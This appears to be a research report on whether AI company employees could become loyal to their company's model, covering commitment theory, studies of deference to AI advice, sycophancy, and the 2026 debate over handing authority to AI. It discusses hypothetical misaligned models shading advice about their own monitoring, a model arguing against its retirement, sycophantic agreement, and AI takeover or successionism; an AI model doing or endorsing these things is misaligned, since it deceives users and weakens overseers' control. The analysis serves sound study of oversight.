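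Becker thought that people often acquire side bets just by taking part in an organisation. In *Behavioral Consistency in Economics and Sociology*, Fontaine contrasts this with economists, who treated commitment as a decision to bind oneself. Both descriptions apply to an AI company. An engineer there knowingly accepts a vesting schedule, but she may never decide to build her life around it.

In 1991, John Meyer and Natalie Allen distinguished three kinds of commitment to an employer. People with affective commitment stay because they feel attached to it, people with continuance commitment stay because they would lose too much by leaving, and people with normative commitment stay because they feel they ought to. Identifying with a company is part of affective commitment, while unvested shares and side bets most directly produce continuance commitment.

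Even that link has been hard to confirm. *Becker's Side-Bet Theory of Commitment Revisited* (1997) describes a 1990 meta-analysis in which Cohen and Lowenberg pooled 50 studies and found little support for Becker. They partly blamed how earlier researchers had measured commitment. *Side-Bet Theory and the Three-Component Model of Organizational Commitment* (2004) reports a survey of 202 employees that used a revised measure of continuance commitment, focused on what people would give up by leaving. All seven categories of side bet were associated with it. The survey is small and shows only correlations, but it tested something closer to what Becker meant.

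Employees who stay because they would lose too much by leaving behave differently from devoted employees. According to *The three-component model of organisational commitment*, people with more of this "continuance commitment" are less likely to plan to quit, but they perform no better than others and sometimes worse. They are also no more willing to help beyond what the job requires. People with more "normative commitment", a sense that they ought to stay, perform better and help more. A company that relies on vesting may therefore get staff who stay until all their shares vest and do only what they have to. They would be unlikely to make unrewarded sacrifices for the company, let alone for its AI.

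People who stay in a job for money may come to care about the work through the reasons they give for staying. *Life's chances and choices* compares the careers of two solicitors, one successful and one not, to see how people become locked into a line of work. It found some support for Becker, but also found that the explanations people construct afterwards do much to keep them going. An engineer who stays for her shares could similarly tell friends that she stays for the mission, and after a few years she might mean it, which would raise her b. A comparison of two solicitors can't show how often that happens, and the explanations might only make staying more comfortable without creating real attachment.

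### When customers follow the salesperson

An engineer can identify strongly with Anthropic without being loyal to Claude. The closest well-studied parallel comes from marketing, where customers can become loyal to a company's representative instead of the company.

The University of Washington's *Relationship marketing builds illusionary loyalty as salespeople capture customers hearts* (2007) describes research on companies that encourage close relationships between customers and sales staff. Customers' loyalty to a salesperson affected sales more than their loyalty to the company did. It also left the company vulnerable, because a salesperson who moved to a competitor could take customers along. Robert Palmatier, who worked on the same problem with Lisa Scheer and Jan-Benedict Steenkamp that year, warned that managers typically measure only loyalty to the company, and so feel secure even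 when much of that loyalty belongs to the salesperson.

AI companies could make the same mistake. Anthropic staff work with Claude all day and may have far more contact with it than with the executives who set the company's strategy. If a survey measured only commitment to Anthropic, an engineer devoted to Claude would probably score high, because Claude is currently at Anthropic.

The parallel works better if the model's personality is stable. A customer can become loyal to a salesperson over ten years because it is the same person each time. An AI company might replace its model several times in that period. If each new version had an unfamiliar personality, users would have to form new attachments. But if the name, manner and apparent values carried over, an engineer could feel that she had worked with one colleague throughout. She would be attached to a character that several models had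 shared, and she might not mind when any one of them was retired.

A stable personality doesn't make the model independent of Anthropic, though. When a salesperson resigns and joins a competitor, the company learns whether its customers were loyal to it or to the salesperson. Claude can't resign, and Anthropic decides what Claude's personality will be. Staff would have to choose between Claude and Anthropic only in unusual cases, such as when the company retrains the model against its stated wishes or when someone steals a copy. Until then, fondness for Claude may just make people fonder of Anthropic.

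Evidence from direct selling supports that possibility. *Unpacking the black box of multifocused customer loyalty* examined 900 pairs of Amway salespeople and customers in China and found that loyalty to the salesperson could strengthen loyalty to the firm. Customers' good feeling toward the salesperson spread to the firm, especially if they saw the two as a single unit. The same could easily happen with Claude and Anthropic, since many people use the names almost interchangeably. But loyalty would then spread from the model to the company, and a stake in the company would lead to allegiance to the model only if it spread the other way.

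Staff also differ from ordinary customers because their shares give them a reason to side with the company whenever it conflicts with the model. Founders who build products on Claude but own no shares in Anthropic are more like the customers in these studies. A founder who refused to switch to a cheaper, better model, even though switching was easy, would closely resemble a customer who follows a favourite salesperson.

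A customer who follows a salesperson usually wants to keep getting good service from someone they trust, and may not care whether the salesperson gets promoted. Similarly, a founder could be attached to working with Claude without giving any weight to Claude's aims. The marketing research shows that customers can become loyal to a representative without the company noticing, but not that they go on to serve the representative's own purposes, as allegiance to an AI would require.

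### Believers may simply be the ones who join

If some AI staff are devoted to a model, a simpler explanation is that they were devoted, or inclined to be, before they applied. Someone who finds AI minds fascinating and important has an obvious reason to work at a company that makes them. In that case, the loyalty came before the shares and led to the job that provided them.

If employees who care about a company's AI stay longer than their colleagues, it can look as if working there changed people's beliefs. Suppose a company hires 1,000 people, of whom 200 already care about its model's aims. After four years, 80% of those 200 are still there, but only half of the other 800. The people who care now number 160 out of 560, so their share has risen from 20% to almost 29%, although nobody has changed their mind. A journalist who visited at the start and again four years later might well conclude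 that working there makes people care about the model.

High pay can also hide conversion. Festinger and Carlsmith discuss an earlier experiment by Kelman, who offered people rewards for publicly contradicting their own opinions. More people accepted when the reward was larger, so the groups he compared contained different sorts of people, and he couldn't tell what effect the reward itself had. The same problem arises on a larger scale at AI companies. Higher salaries attract people who would not have come for the mission alone, which fits the worry about newer recruits that Axios attributed to Amodei. Average devotion could then fall even while individual employees were becoming more devoted.

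To separate the two, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. They could ask applicants about the model's aims before the company made any offers and again some years later. Applicants who turned down an offer would make a useful but imperfect comparison group, since their reasons for declining may also affect their views of the model. Assigning stakes at random, as in the Israeli experiment, would be better still. A company could come close to this by randomly varying the size of its grants, but few employees would accept that.

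If most devoted staff arrive that way, a company should try to identify them in interviews, although coached candidates make this difficult. If the work makes people devoted, screening applicants won't help much, and the company would do better to keep the same person from spending years both arguing for a model and deciding what happens to it.

Selection can also act on whole organisations. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who writes under the name "roon". Roon argued that it is easy to oppose handing authority to AI in principle, but that nothing has predicted success in recent decades as well as taking the prospect of very powerful AI seriously and, in effect, trading with a future world of machines. Roon added that organisations, whatever their original goal, converge on bringing that future about faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

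roon's statement seems to describe the whole path from a bet to devotion. It is interesting as testimony because roon works at one of the leading companies, but roon offered no data. Most of what it describes could also happen without any change in beliefs or loyalties. If companies that invest heavily in machines outcompete the others, they will be the ones that survive, even if their managers want only profit. Only the phrase about giving more of oneself suggests such a change, and it isn't clear whether roon meant devotion or just more money, time and control.

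Mowshowitz also quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who spoke to the *New York Times* about the same debate and described a feeling of inevitability and helplessness among people who build AI. Some of them, she said, want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. Although they are giving a great deal of themselves to machine progress, they sound more like Becker's employees, who have made too many side bets to leave, than like converts.

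## Deferring to a model's judgment

If someone's loyalty moved from an AI company to its model, colleagues would probably first notice how often that person followed the model's recommendations. Suppose an engineer has to choose between two training runs, and Claude recommends the second. She could treat the recommendation as evidence, like a colleague's opinion, and still pick the first run if her own data favoured it. She could defer, replacing her own judgment with Claude's. Or she could obey out of loyalty, picking the second run because Claude seems to want it.

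Her choice alone doesn't show whether she deferred to Claude's judgment or obeyed it out of loyalty, though only obeying out of loyalty requires her to care about Claude's aims. Her reasons would become clearer if Claude's advice on training runs kept turning out badly. She would stop following it if she had deferred because she thought Claude the better judge, whereas bad results alone would give her no reason to stop if she had obeyed out of loyalty.

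### When it makes sense to defer

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He answers that an authority has to help people do what they already have reason to do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Authority*, 2004, revised 2025). On his "normal justification thesis", a person normally has authority over someone who would probably act better on her own reasons by following that person's directives than by working from those reasons directly.

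This account also holds that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the person who receives them. For the engineer, those include the cost of each run and its chance of fixing the fault, but not what Claude would prefer for itself. The directive should also replace her own weighing of those reasons, rather than being added as another reason.

Simple arithmetic supports that second claim, even though it sounds like an invitation to stop thinking. Suppose she and Claude disagree in 20 cases, and Claude is right in 14 of them and she in 6. If she always defers, she gets 14 right. If she overrules Claude in half the cases, and picks those cases no better than chance, she gets only 10 right on average, 7 where she defers and 3 where she overrules. However, Raz did allow people to overrule an authority when it has clearly made a mistake.

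Raz wrote mainly about governments, which issue commands. Advice from Claude is closer to a doctor's diagnosis, which gives a patient a reason to believe something. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected to Raz with the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following the adviser's instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore them, but doesn't have to answer to the adviser for it. Similarly, an engineer who ignores Claude's good advice may waste a week without wronging Claude. If she felt she had let Claude down, she would be treating it as someone she answers to, as well as a good judge.

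Raz's account suggests two tests for telling sensible deference from loyalty. One concerns the model's track record. Raz treats authority as piecemeal, so a model might deserve deference about software faults but none about which products customers will buy. Someone who defers for Raz's reasons should defer less on subjects where the model does badly, and she needs some way of knowing how well it does. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* discusses Raz's requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate.

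The other test is whether she still defers when the question is about the model's own fate, such as whether to retrain or replace it. A model with aims of its own would have a stake in the answer, and a good record on software faults is little evidence that its advice would be impartial. Raz also thought that it is sometimes more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly, and whether to keep a powerful system running could be such a decision. An engineer who defers only because she respects Claude's competence should therefore become more cautious here, whereas loyalty would give her no reason to.

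### People follow bad advice without any loyalty

Someone who keeps following a model on a subject where it does badly may not have noticed its mistakes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because a model trained largely on text would tend to invent an answer. Each participant was asked six questions and could decline to answer any of them.

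In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the third experiment, which also measured confidence, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Those with access to AI asked it for advice a little less often and got 17% right instead of 10%, still far below the 33% that people got right without it.

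These participants deferred to the model even though they had no history with it and no shares in an AI company. Marcoccia and colleagues chose a weak model on purpose, and the stronger models they checked got most of the questions right. Participants got no feedback on their answers, so the experiments can't show what people do once they know a model's record is poor.

Shaw and Nave came closer to testing that in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They studied people's uncritical adoption of AI answers, which they call "cognitive surrender," in three experiments with more than 1,300 people, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). In the third, half of the 450 participants earned 20-cent bonuses and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, as PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable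 to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports. The bonuses and feedback together reduced deference, but the design can't separate their effects, and people who received both still accepted more than half of the faulty advice.

A model's record may matter even less on moral questions. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found that people judged each piece of advice on its own rather than by the model's past performance. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though bad reasons may have made it less persuasive.

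Experts also defer to wrong suggestions, though less than novices do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' from 79.7% to 19.8%. Ten correct suggestions in a row gave the radiologists some reason to trust the later ones, but they could also check each suggestion against the mammogram.

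Doctors in ordinary practice may be more independent than this suggests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where researchers checked whether physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments. They could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it wouldn't reveal deference where the physician and the chatbot would have agreed anyway.

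### How sensible people stop checking

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The review also notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. They may do so out of laziness, but deferring can also be a reasonable response to the effort checking takes.

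*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. In its example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. For a worker of middling efficiency, the effort of doing the task by hand subtracts 2.5 from the worker's payoff. Any effort also subtracts 30% as much from the employer's payoff. Running the AI subtracts nothing from either.

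The worker can expect 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0 from working by hand and 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 from delegating without checking. The same formulas give the employer's results and those for a worker who is good at spotting the AI's errors.

| What the worker does | Worker gets | Employer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
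| Delegates and checks skilfully | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The skilled checker catches about 58% of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, which raises the success rate to 80%. Checking isn't worth the effort for a worker who is bad at spotting errors, so she delegates everything and checks nothing. She does this even though she has no feelings about the AI and isn't mistaken about its reliability. Her employer then does worse than before it had the AI. A small difference in checking skill can abruptly shift a worker from one way of working to another.

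Huang and colleagues consider one worker at a time. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) asks what happens when many people make the same choice, and calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Hila ranks the payoffs without giving them values, so the numbers here are invented to fit the ranking. They show the payoffs for two teams at an AI company, with Team A's first.

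| | Team B checks | Team B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Team A checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Team A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both teams check their model's work, they can rely on each other's results and get 3 points each. If one team delegates to its model and stops checking, it finishes sooner and still has reliable results to build on, so it gets 4. The team that keeps checking falls behind, has to build on unreliable work and gets 1. Each team gains a point by delegating whatever the other does, so both delegate and get 2 each.

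Hila calls the larger version of this "delegation lock-in". Each user's benefit is P/C + rn, where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, n is the number of people delegating, and r is the gain from each additional person working the same way. Suppose C is 2 and r is 0.1. With 10 people delegating and a quality of 10, each gets 5 + 1 = 6. With 40 people delegating, quality might fall to 8 because nobody catches the errors, but each person gets 4 + 4 = 8, so people keep joining even though the work is getting worse.

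Hila's argument is theoretical, without data, and Hila doesn't think lock-in is inevitable. Some people will always want to understand or verify what they use. Small groups can agree on rules by talking, and larger organisations can require audits and records of where results came from.

In a company that had locked in to deferring to its model, most of the people who routinely accepted the model's judgment would be doing so only to keep up with their colleagues, though an outsider might mistake this for devotion. To find out which it was, a manager could fund checking, for instance by giving each team protected time for it. People who had stopped checking because of the pressure would probably start again, while people who deferred out of loyalty would be less interested in doing so.

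### What users hand over to Claude

Letting a model decide what is right, or whether to leave one's husband, is more personal than letting it rate a mammogram. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of deference in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, including purely technical ones. Another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard when there are only four levels.

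The researchers couldn't see what users believed or did afterwards, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. They also recorded how often users treated Claude as an authority. Anthropic published the rates of severe cases.

| What was at stake | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
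|---|---|---|
| Facts | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | The user relies on Claude for moral judgments in general | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority | The user treats Claude as a sovereign or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild cases, such as occasionally asking Claude's opinion on a moral question, were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for facts, values and actions. The row on facts doesn't measure deference directly, because it depends on what Claude told the user. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring isn't harmful in itself, since children reasonably defer to parents and patients to doctors.

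Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. The study therefore offers little evidence about engineers who let Claude plan their experiments. It did find extreme submission, with some users calling Claude "Master", asking its permission for small decisions and describing serving it as their purpose in life. These cases can mislead, though. Some were role-play, and in others the classifier had picked up users who wanted Claude to call *them* master. The role users most often gave Claude was expert or mentor.

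The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users had apparently acted on Claude's advice or moral judgments in ways that weren't true to themselves, and some of these users wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. Users who had come to believe something false still rated the conversation well. People who rate conversations aren't typical, but this kind of regret is at least a sign that someone was deferring in the hope of a good result, since a loyal follower would have less reason to feel let down.

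The researchers grouped together about 50 cases in which users had adopted elaborate false beliefs, some of them about "AI consciousness and corporate abuse". The group also included people who believed in secret surveillance or aliens, so we can't tell how many were worried about Claude's fate, or whether any acted for its sake.

### When the model agrees with its user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It makes deference hard to interpret, because someone who follows a sycophantic model's advice may be following his own wishes. Suppose a manager who wants to skip a safety test asks Claude whether the test is necessary. Claude infers that he hopes to hear no, and says no. When he tells his team that Claude advised against the test, he seems to be deferring to Claude, even though Claude's answer was based on what he wanted.

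Sharma and colleagues found that conversations most often distorted users' beliefs when the model validated what they already thought. Outright fabrication was rare. Typically, a user looked for confirmation, received it and built on it. Anthropic concludes that users mostly give up their judgment voluntarily, and that making models less sycophantic is necessary but won't be enough. That conclusion suits Anthropic, since it makes the model, but the conversations do support the claim that users seek approval.

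How often someone follows a model's advice is a poor measure of how much they defer to it. Suppose a manager asks Claude ten questions, and Claude agrees with him on nine. If he ignores its advice on the tenth, he has followed it 90% of the time without once giving up his own view. An observer can only tell whether he defers by looking at advice he didn't want, which requires knowing what he wanted before he asked.

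Sycophancy also makes it harder to learn a model's view of its own retirement. An engineer who is fond of an old model might ask it, in a way that makes her feelings obvious, whether the company should retire it. If the model argues against retirement, it may be repeating her opinion. The same model might tell a colleague who is impatient to replace it that it should be retired. Before concluding that the engineer is serving the model's aims, someone would have to ask the model the same question several times in neutral terms to see whether it has a consistent view at all.

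### When the model is the better judge

It usually makes sense to defer to a better judge. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. On these cases, at least, the physicians with access would probably have done better by deferring more.

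The trial used written cases rather than patients, and its model is now old. Newer models have better judgment than their users on many more subjects, so deferring to them is more reasonable and is weaker evidence of loyalty.

A model's good record doesn't establish what its aims are. A misaligned model could give excellent advice on a thousand software faults and bad advice only on how closely to monitor it. An engineer who trusted the model because of its earlier advice could then serve its aims without any change in her own loyalties. Whether her deference comes from trust or loyalty, it matters to a company worried about the outcome, and independent checks on high-stakes decisions would help in either case.

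Routine deference is very weak evidence that someone's loyalties have changed, as the earlier calculation with invented rates suggested. Continuing to defer on subjects where the model does badly adds little, because many participants in the experiments did the same with no loyalty to explain it. Deference would be stronger evidence if the person had seen the model's failures, had time to check its answers and followed it against her own wishes.

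Continued deference when the model's own future is at stake would be better evidence of loyalty, but nobody appears to have measured it among AI company staff. A company could test it by giving employees a short memo against retraining its model. Some would see the memo attributed to the model, and others would see the same memo attributed to a rival's model or a human reviewer. A second set of memos on a routine question, such as which database to buy, would show how much employees trusted each source in general. If they gave their own model's memo extra weight only when its future was at stake, respect for its competence couldn't explain the difference. Fondness for the model still could, since employees lose nothing by agreeing with a memo. The result would be much more convincing if the employees who agreed with the model also stood to lose money by doing so.

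## The argument for handing authority to AI, and whether it is a form of allegiance

In late 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about a handover, the deliberate transfer of authority over society from humans to AI systems. Support for this has become known as handoverism. An engineer who lets Claude choose a training run can overrule it the next day, but a handover would be much harder to reverse. Some supporters work at the companies whose systems might receive the authority, so outsiders could easily suspect them of having become loyal to those systems.

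Whether that suspicion is fair depends on why someone supports handing authority to AI. They may think that AI would govern better than people do, that the handover will happen whatever anyone wants, or that AI deserves to take humanity's place. Many people hold one of these views and reject the others.

### The case that AI would govern better

Scott Alexander, whose blog is widely read in Silicon Valley, made the best-known case for handing authority to AI in his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover". Alexander treats the state as a service provider and judges it by how well it supplies things like safe streets and fair courts. On this view, if an AI could supply them better than any cabinet, people who insisted on human rulers would be choosing worse services because of who provides them.

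Alexander describes several possible arrangements, and Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, says Alexander seems to favour the fifth, titled "God". People would first build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the goals they wanted. Alexander would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", and suggests prompting it to arrange the world as it sees fit. This argument gives no reason to obey an AI that people haven't first judged to be fully aligned.

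A more modest version of the argument relies on track records. According to Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, supporters argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, they argue, if AI proves better than anyone at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical.

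That works well for driving, where anyone can count the crashes and the passenger still chooses the destination. But a government also has to choose its goals, and a safety record can't settle whether a country should accept slower growth for the sake of equality. A good record would therefore support giving AI many jobs, but not final authority.

The researcher Tom Davidson argued that it could be worse for one person or a small group to use advanced AI to seize control of the world than for an AI to seize control itself. Developers train models to be honest and kind and can monitor what they do, whereas evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in people. Davidson also saw an important counterargument, which is that an AI that seized power would have shown that its training had failed, and its values might be so alien that it would create nothing people care about.

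Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, explains in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) why a human takeover is becoming easier to imagine. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. Ball warns that machines may soon fight, administer and produce the revenue, so that a ruler no longer needs the public's consent. Ball concludes that human institutions should keep the leading role and that no small group should be able to dominate the rest.

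Ball and Davidson fear much the same thing, and avoiding both an AI takeover and a human one would be better than either. Davidson's comparison therefore supports handing authority to AI only if keeping people in charge is likely to lead to a human takeover.

### The belief that handover is inevitable

Teslo describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that permanent rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once there was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He still thought AI rule would be much better than everyone dying, which he feared most.

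Ball calls this outlook "the silent consensus" in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry agree because they share an intuition that the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He told Mills that some people do think it is good.

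Ball rejects the consensus and thinks the job market counts against it. He argued that someone who held this view five or ten years ago, if told what today's systems can do, would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. That is reasonable evidence that believers overestimated the pace, but weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, because what they predicted could still happen ten years later than they expected. Ball accepted that he might be wrong, and said that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones.

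*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose control to AI without a takeover or any decision to give it up. It argues that economies and governments have served human interests largely because they needed human workers, voters and taxpayers. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute, decision-makers face pressure to use fewer people, and competitors displace those who resist. Companies that gain from this use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

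Suppose two shipping companies compete, and one lets AI set its prices, plan its routes and choose its managers. If that company grows faster, the other must copy it or shrink, even if every director at both would rather keep people in charge. A law could stop them, but by the time one is proposed, the first company may be rich enough to lobby against it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe this as an existential catastrophe and want research and policy to prevent it. So a person can believe that the pressure towards AI control is very strong without wanting to add to it. Going from "this will probably happen" to "I should help it happen" takes a further step, which may be easy for someone who stands to profit.

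*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* describes what Kulveit sees as a change in Matthew Barnett's view of a future in which AI displaces people. In 2023, Barnett thought this outcome would be very bad but might be avoidable, for instance by using AI to improve forecasting and coordination. By 2025, by Kulveit's summary, Barnett and his co-authors were arguing that it was inevitable and good and should come faster.

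In 2025 Barnett also co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. This stake seems to have changed Barnett's beliefs, but the new beliefs may have come first and led to the startup. Kulveit admits missing most of what Barnett wrote in between, and those writings might show that ordinary arguments changed Barnett's mind.

Claims of inevitability also warrant caution because of who makes them. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the people who promote the idea are also building the technology and present themselves as the only ones who can make it safe. If everyone at the leading companies believes that nobody can stop, nobody will try, and the prediction will come true partly because they believed it.

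### The belief that AI deserves to replace humanity

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Most supporters of handover expect humans to survive and live comfortably under AI rule, so they aren't successionists.

Teslo reports overhearing people in San Francisco say that it would be fine for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Her main written example is Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which proposes that creating a successor might be humanity's purpose. Davis compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system. Elon Musk has used the same image and called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a great success for a "biological bootloader". Teslo thinks the view is neither popular nor common.

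The case for successionism depends on what the successor would be like. If future AI systems had rich experiences and cared for one another, someone might see them as humanity's descendants and be glad to make room for them. But a machine that covered the galaxy in paper clips and felt nothing would be a poor successor, however capable. Nobody can confidently predict which kind current research would produce, so even a convinced successionist has reason not to hurry.

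### Consent and self-determination

Teslo's main objection to handover would apply even if the AI were kind. People would become "the comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer chose. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. This challenges the idea of the state as a service provider, because citizens also argue about what to want, and they can dismiss a government that runs the hospitals well but starts a war they oppose.

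A supporter could reply that people might vote to hand authority to an AI and keep the right to vote again. Voters could then take back the AI's authority, and much of Teslo's objection would no longer apply. Alexander's "God" seems to go further, since it would choose humanity's direction.

Jack Despain Zhou (2026), who writes as Tracing Woodgrains, argues in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* that no one could meet Alexander's condition. In Zhou's view, every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills. Perfect alignment is therefore impossible, because there is no single human will to align an AI with, and no mind is fully aligned even within itself. Zhou argues that any permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it, and concludes, "I do not consent."

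Zhou's argument shows that an AI couldn't give everyone what they want. Human governments can't either, and Alexander's argument requires only that an AI do better than they do. The point about permanence is harder to answer, because the losing side in an election can organise and win the next one, but an all-powerful ruler may never allow another election.

Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) addresses who would decide. Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, is responding to a different essay by Alexander, which defends a strategy called Plan C. Under this plan, AI companies that take alignment seriously would race ahead of the others. When the technology was about to become very dangerous, they would pause together and work on making one AI as safe as possible, then release it just before less careful companies caught up.

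Buterin objects that the plan involves trusting a small coalition because its members are sure of their own good intentions. He borrows Alexander's old test for political tactics, which favours methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Honest debate passes, at least in good conditions, but a secretive race to build the strongest AI fails because it works equally well for anyone who can win it, right or wrong. By that standard, a handover arranged by one company would be suspect even if its staff happened to be right.

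### What the critics would do instead

Mowshowitz also opposes handover, but he thinks most of its critics have no workable alternative. He writes in *AI #197* (2026) that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." As far as he can tell, the other proposals for living with superintelligence would either lead to something worse or soon collapse. The only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

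Competition might lead countries to stop requiring human approval of AI decisions. Suppose two rival countries each have a superintelligence and require human officials to approve its decisions. Approval takes a day, while the machines could act in a second. In a crisis, the country that drops the requirement gains a large advantage, so each has a reason to drop it first. Keeping people in charge would then require an agreement that let each country check whether the other was complying.

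People at OpenAI have made two proposals for dealing with this. Mowshowitz describes one by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who would use AI to monitor other AI and keep aligned systems more capable than misaligned ones. The misaligned ones would have to stay too weak to endanger the world. Barak himself says the current path doesn't lead there, and Mowshowitz points out that the plan needs a cap on the speed of progress and that Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce one.

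The other comes from OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on the limits. OpenAI has suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

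In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The limits would be "evolving", so whoever sets them could keep raising them. A score for predicting text is also weak evidence of whether people could still overrule a system. But a shared limit would at least address the race between rivals, unlike a promise from a single company.

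Mowshowitz's criticism applies to people who want to build superintelligence and also stay in charge of it, but not to those who would refuse to build it. It doesn't make handover any safer, but it explains how someone with no fondness for any AI could reluctantly support handover after concluding that the alternatives are worse.

### What people at Anthropic believe

On November 25, 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. The report cited people familiar with internal discussions. Mills connected this view with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and quoted remarks Amodei had made over several years.

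| Subject | What Amodei had said |
|---|---|
| Safety | In life-critical cases, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though society will need time to adapt |
| Defence | Fully autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary to defend democracy, if adversaries deploy them first |
| Research | AI systems could lead projects and give orders to humans |
| The economy | In one possible future, AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by rules derived from human values |

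The same article noted that Amodei had described many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills also cited a company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

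Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

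Amodei's main complaint was that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes handing over governance but thinks that letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is clearly desirable in many cases. He would slow or stop some uses, including those that threaten severe job losses or let AI build its successors without enough supervision.

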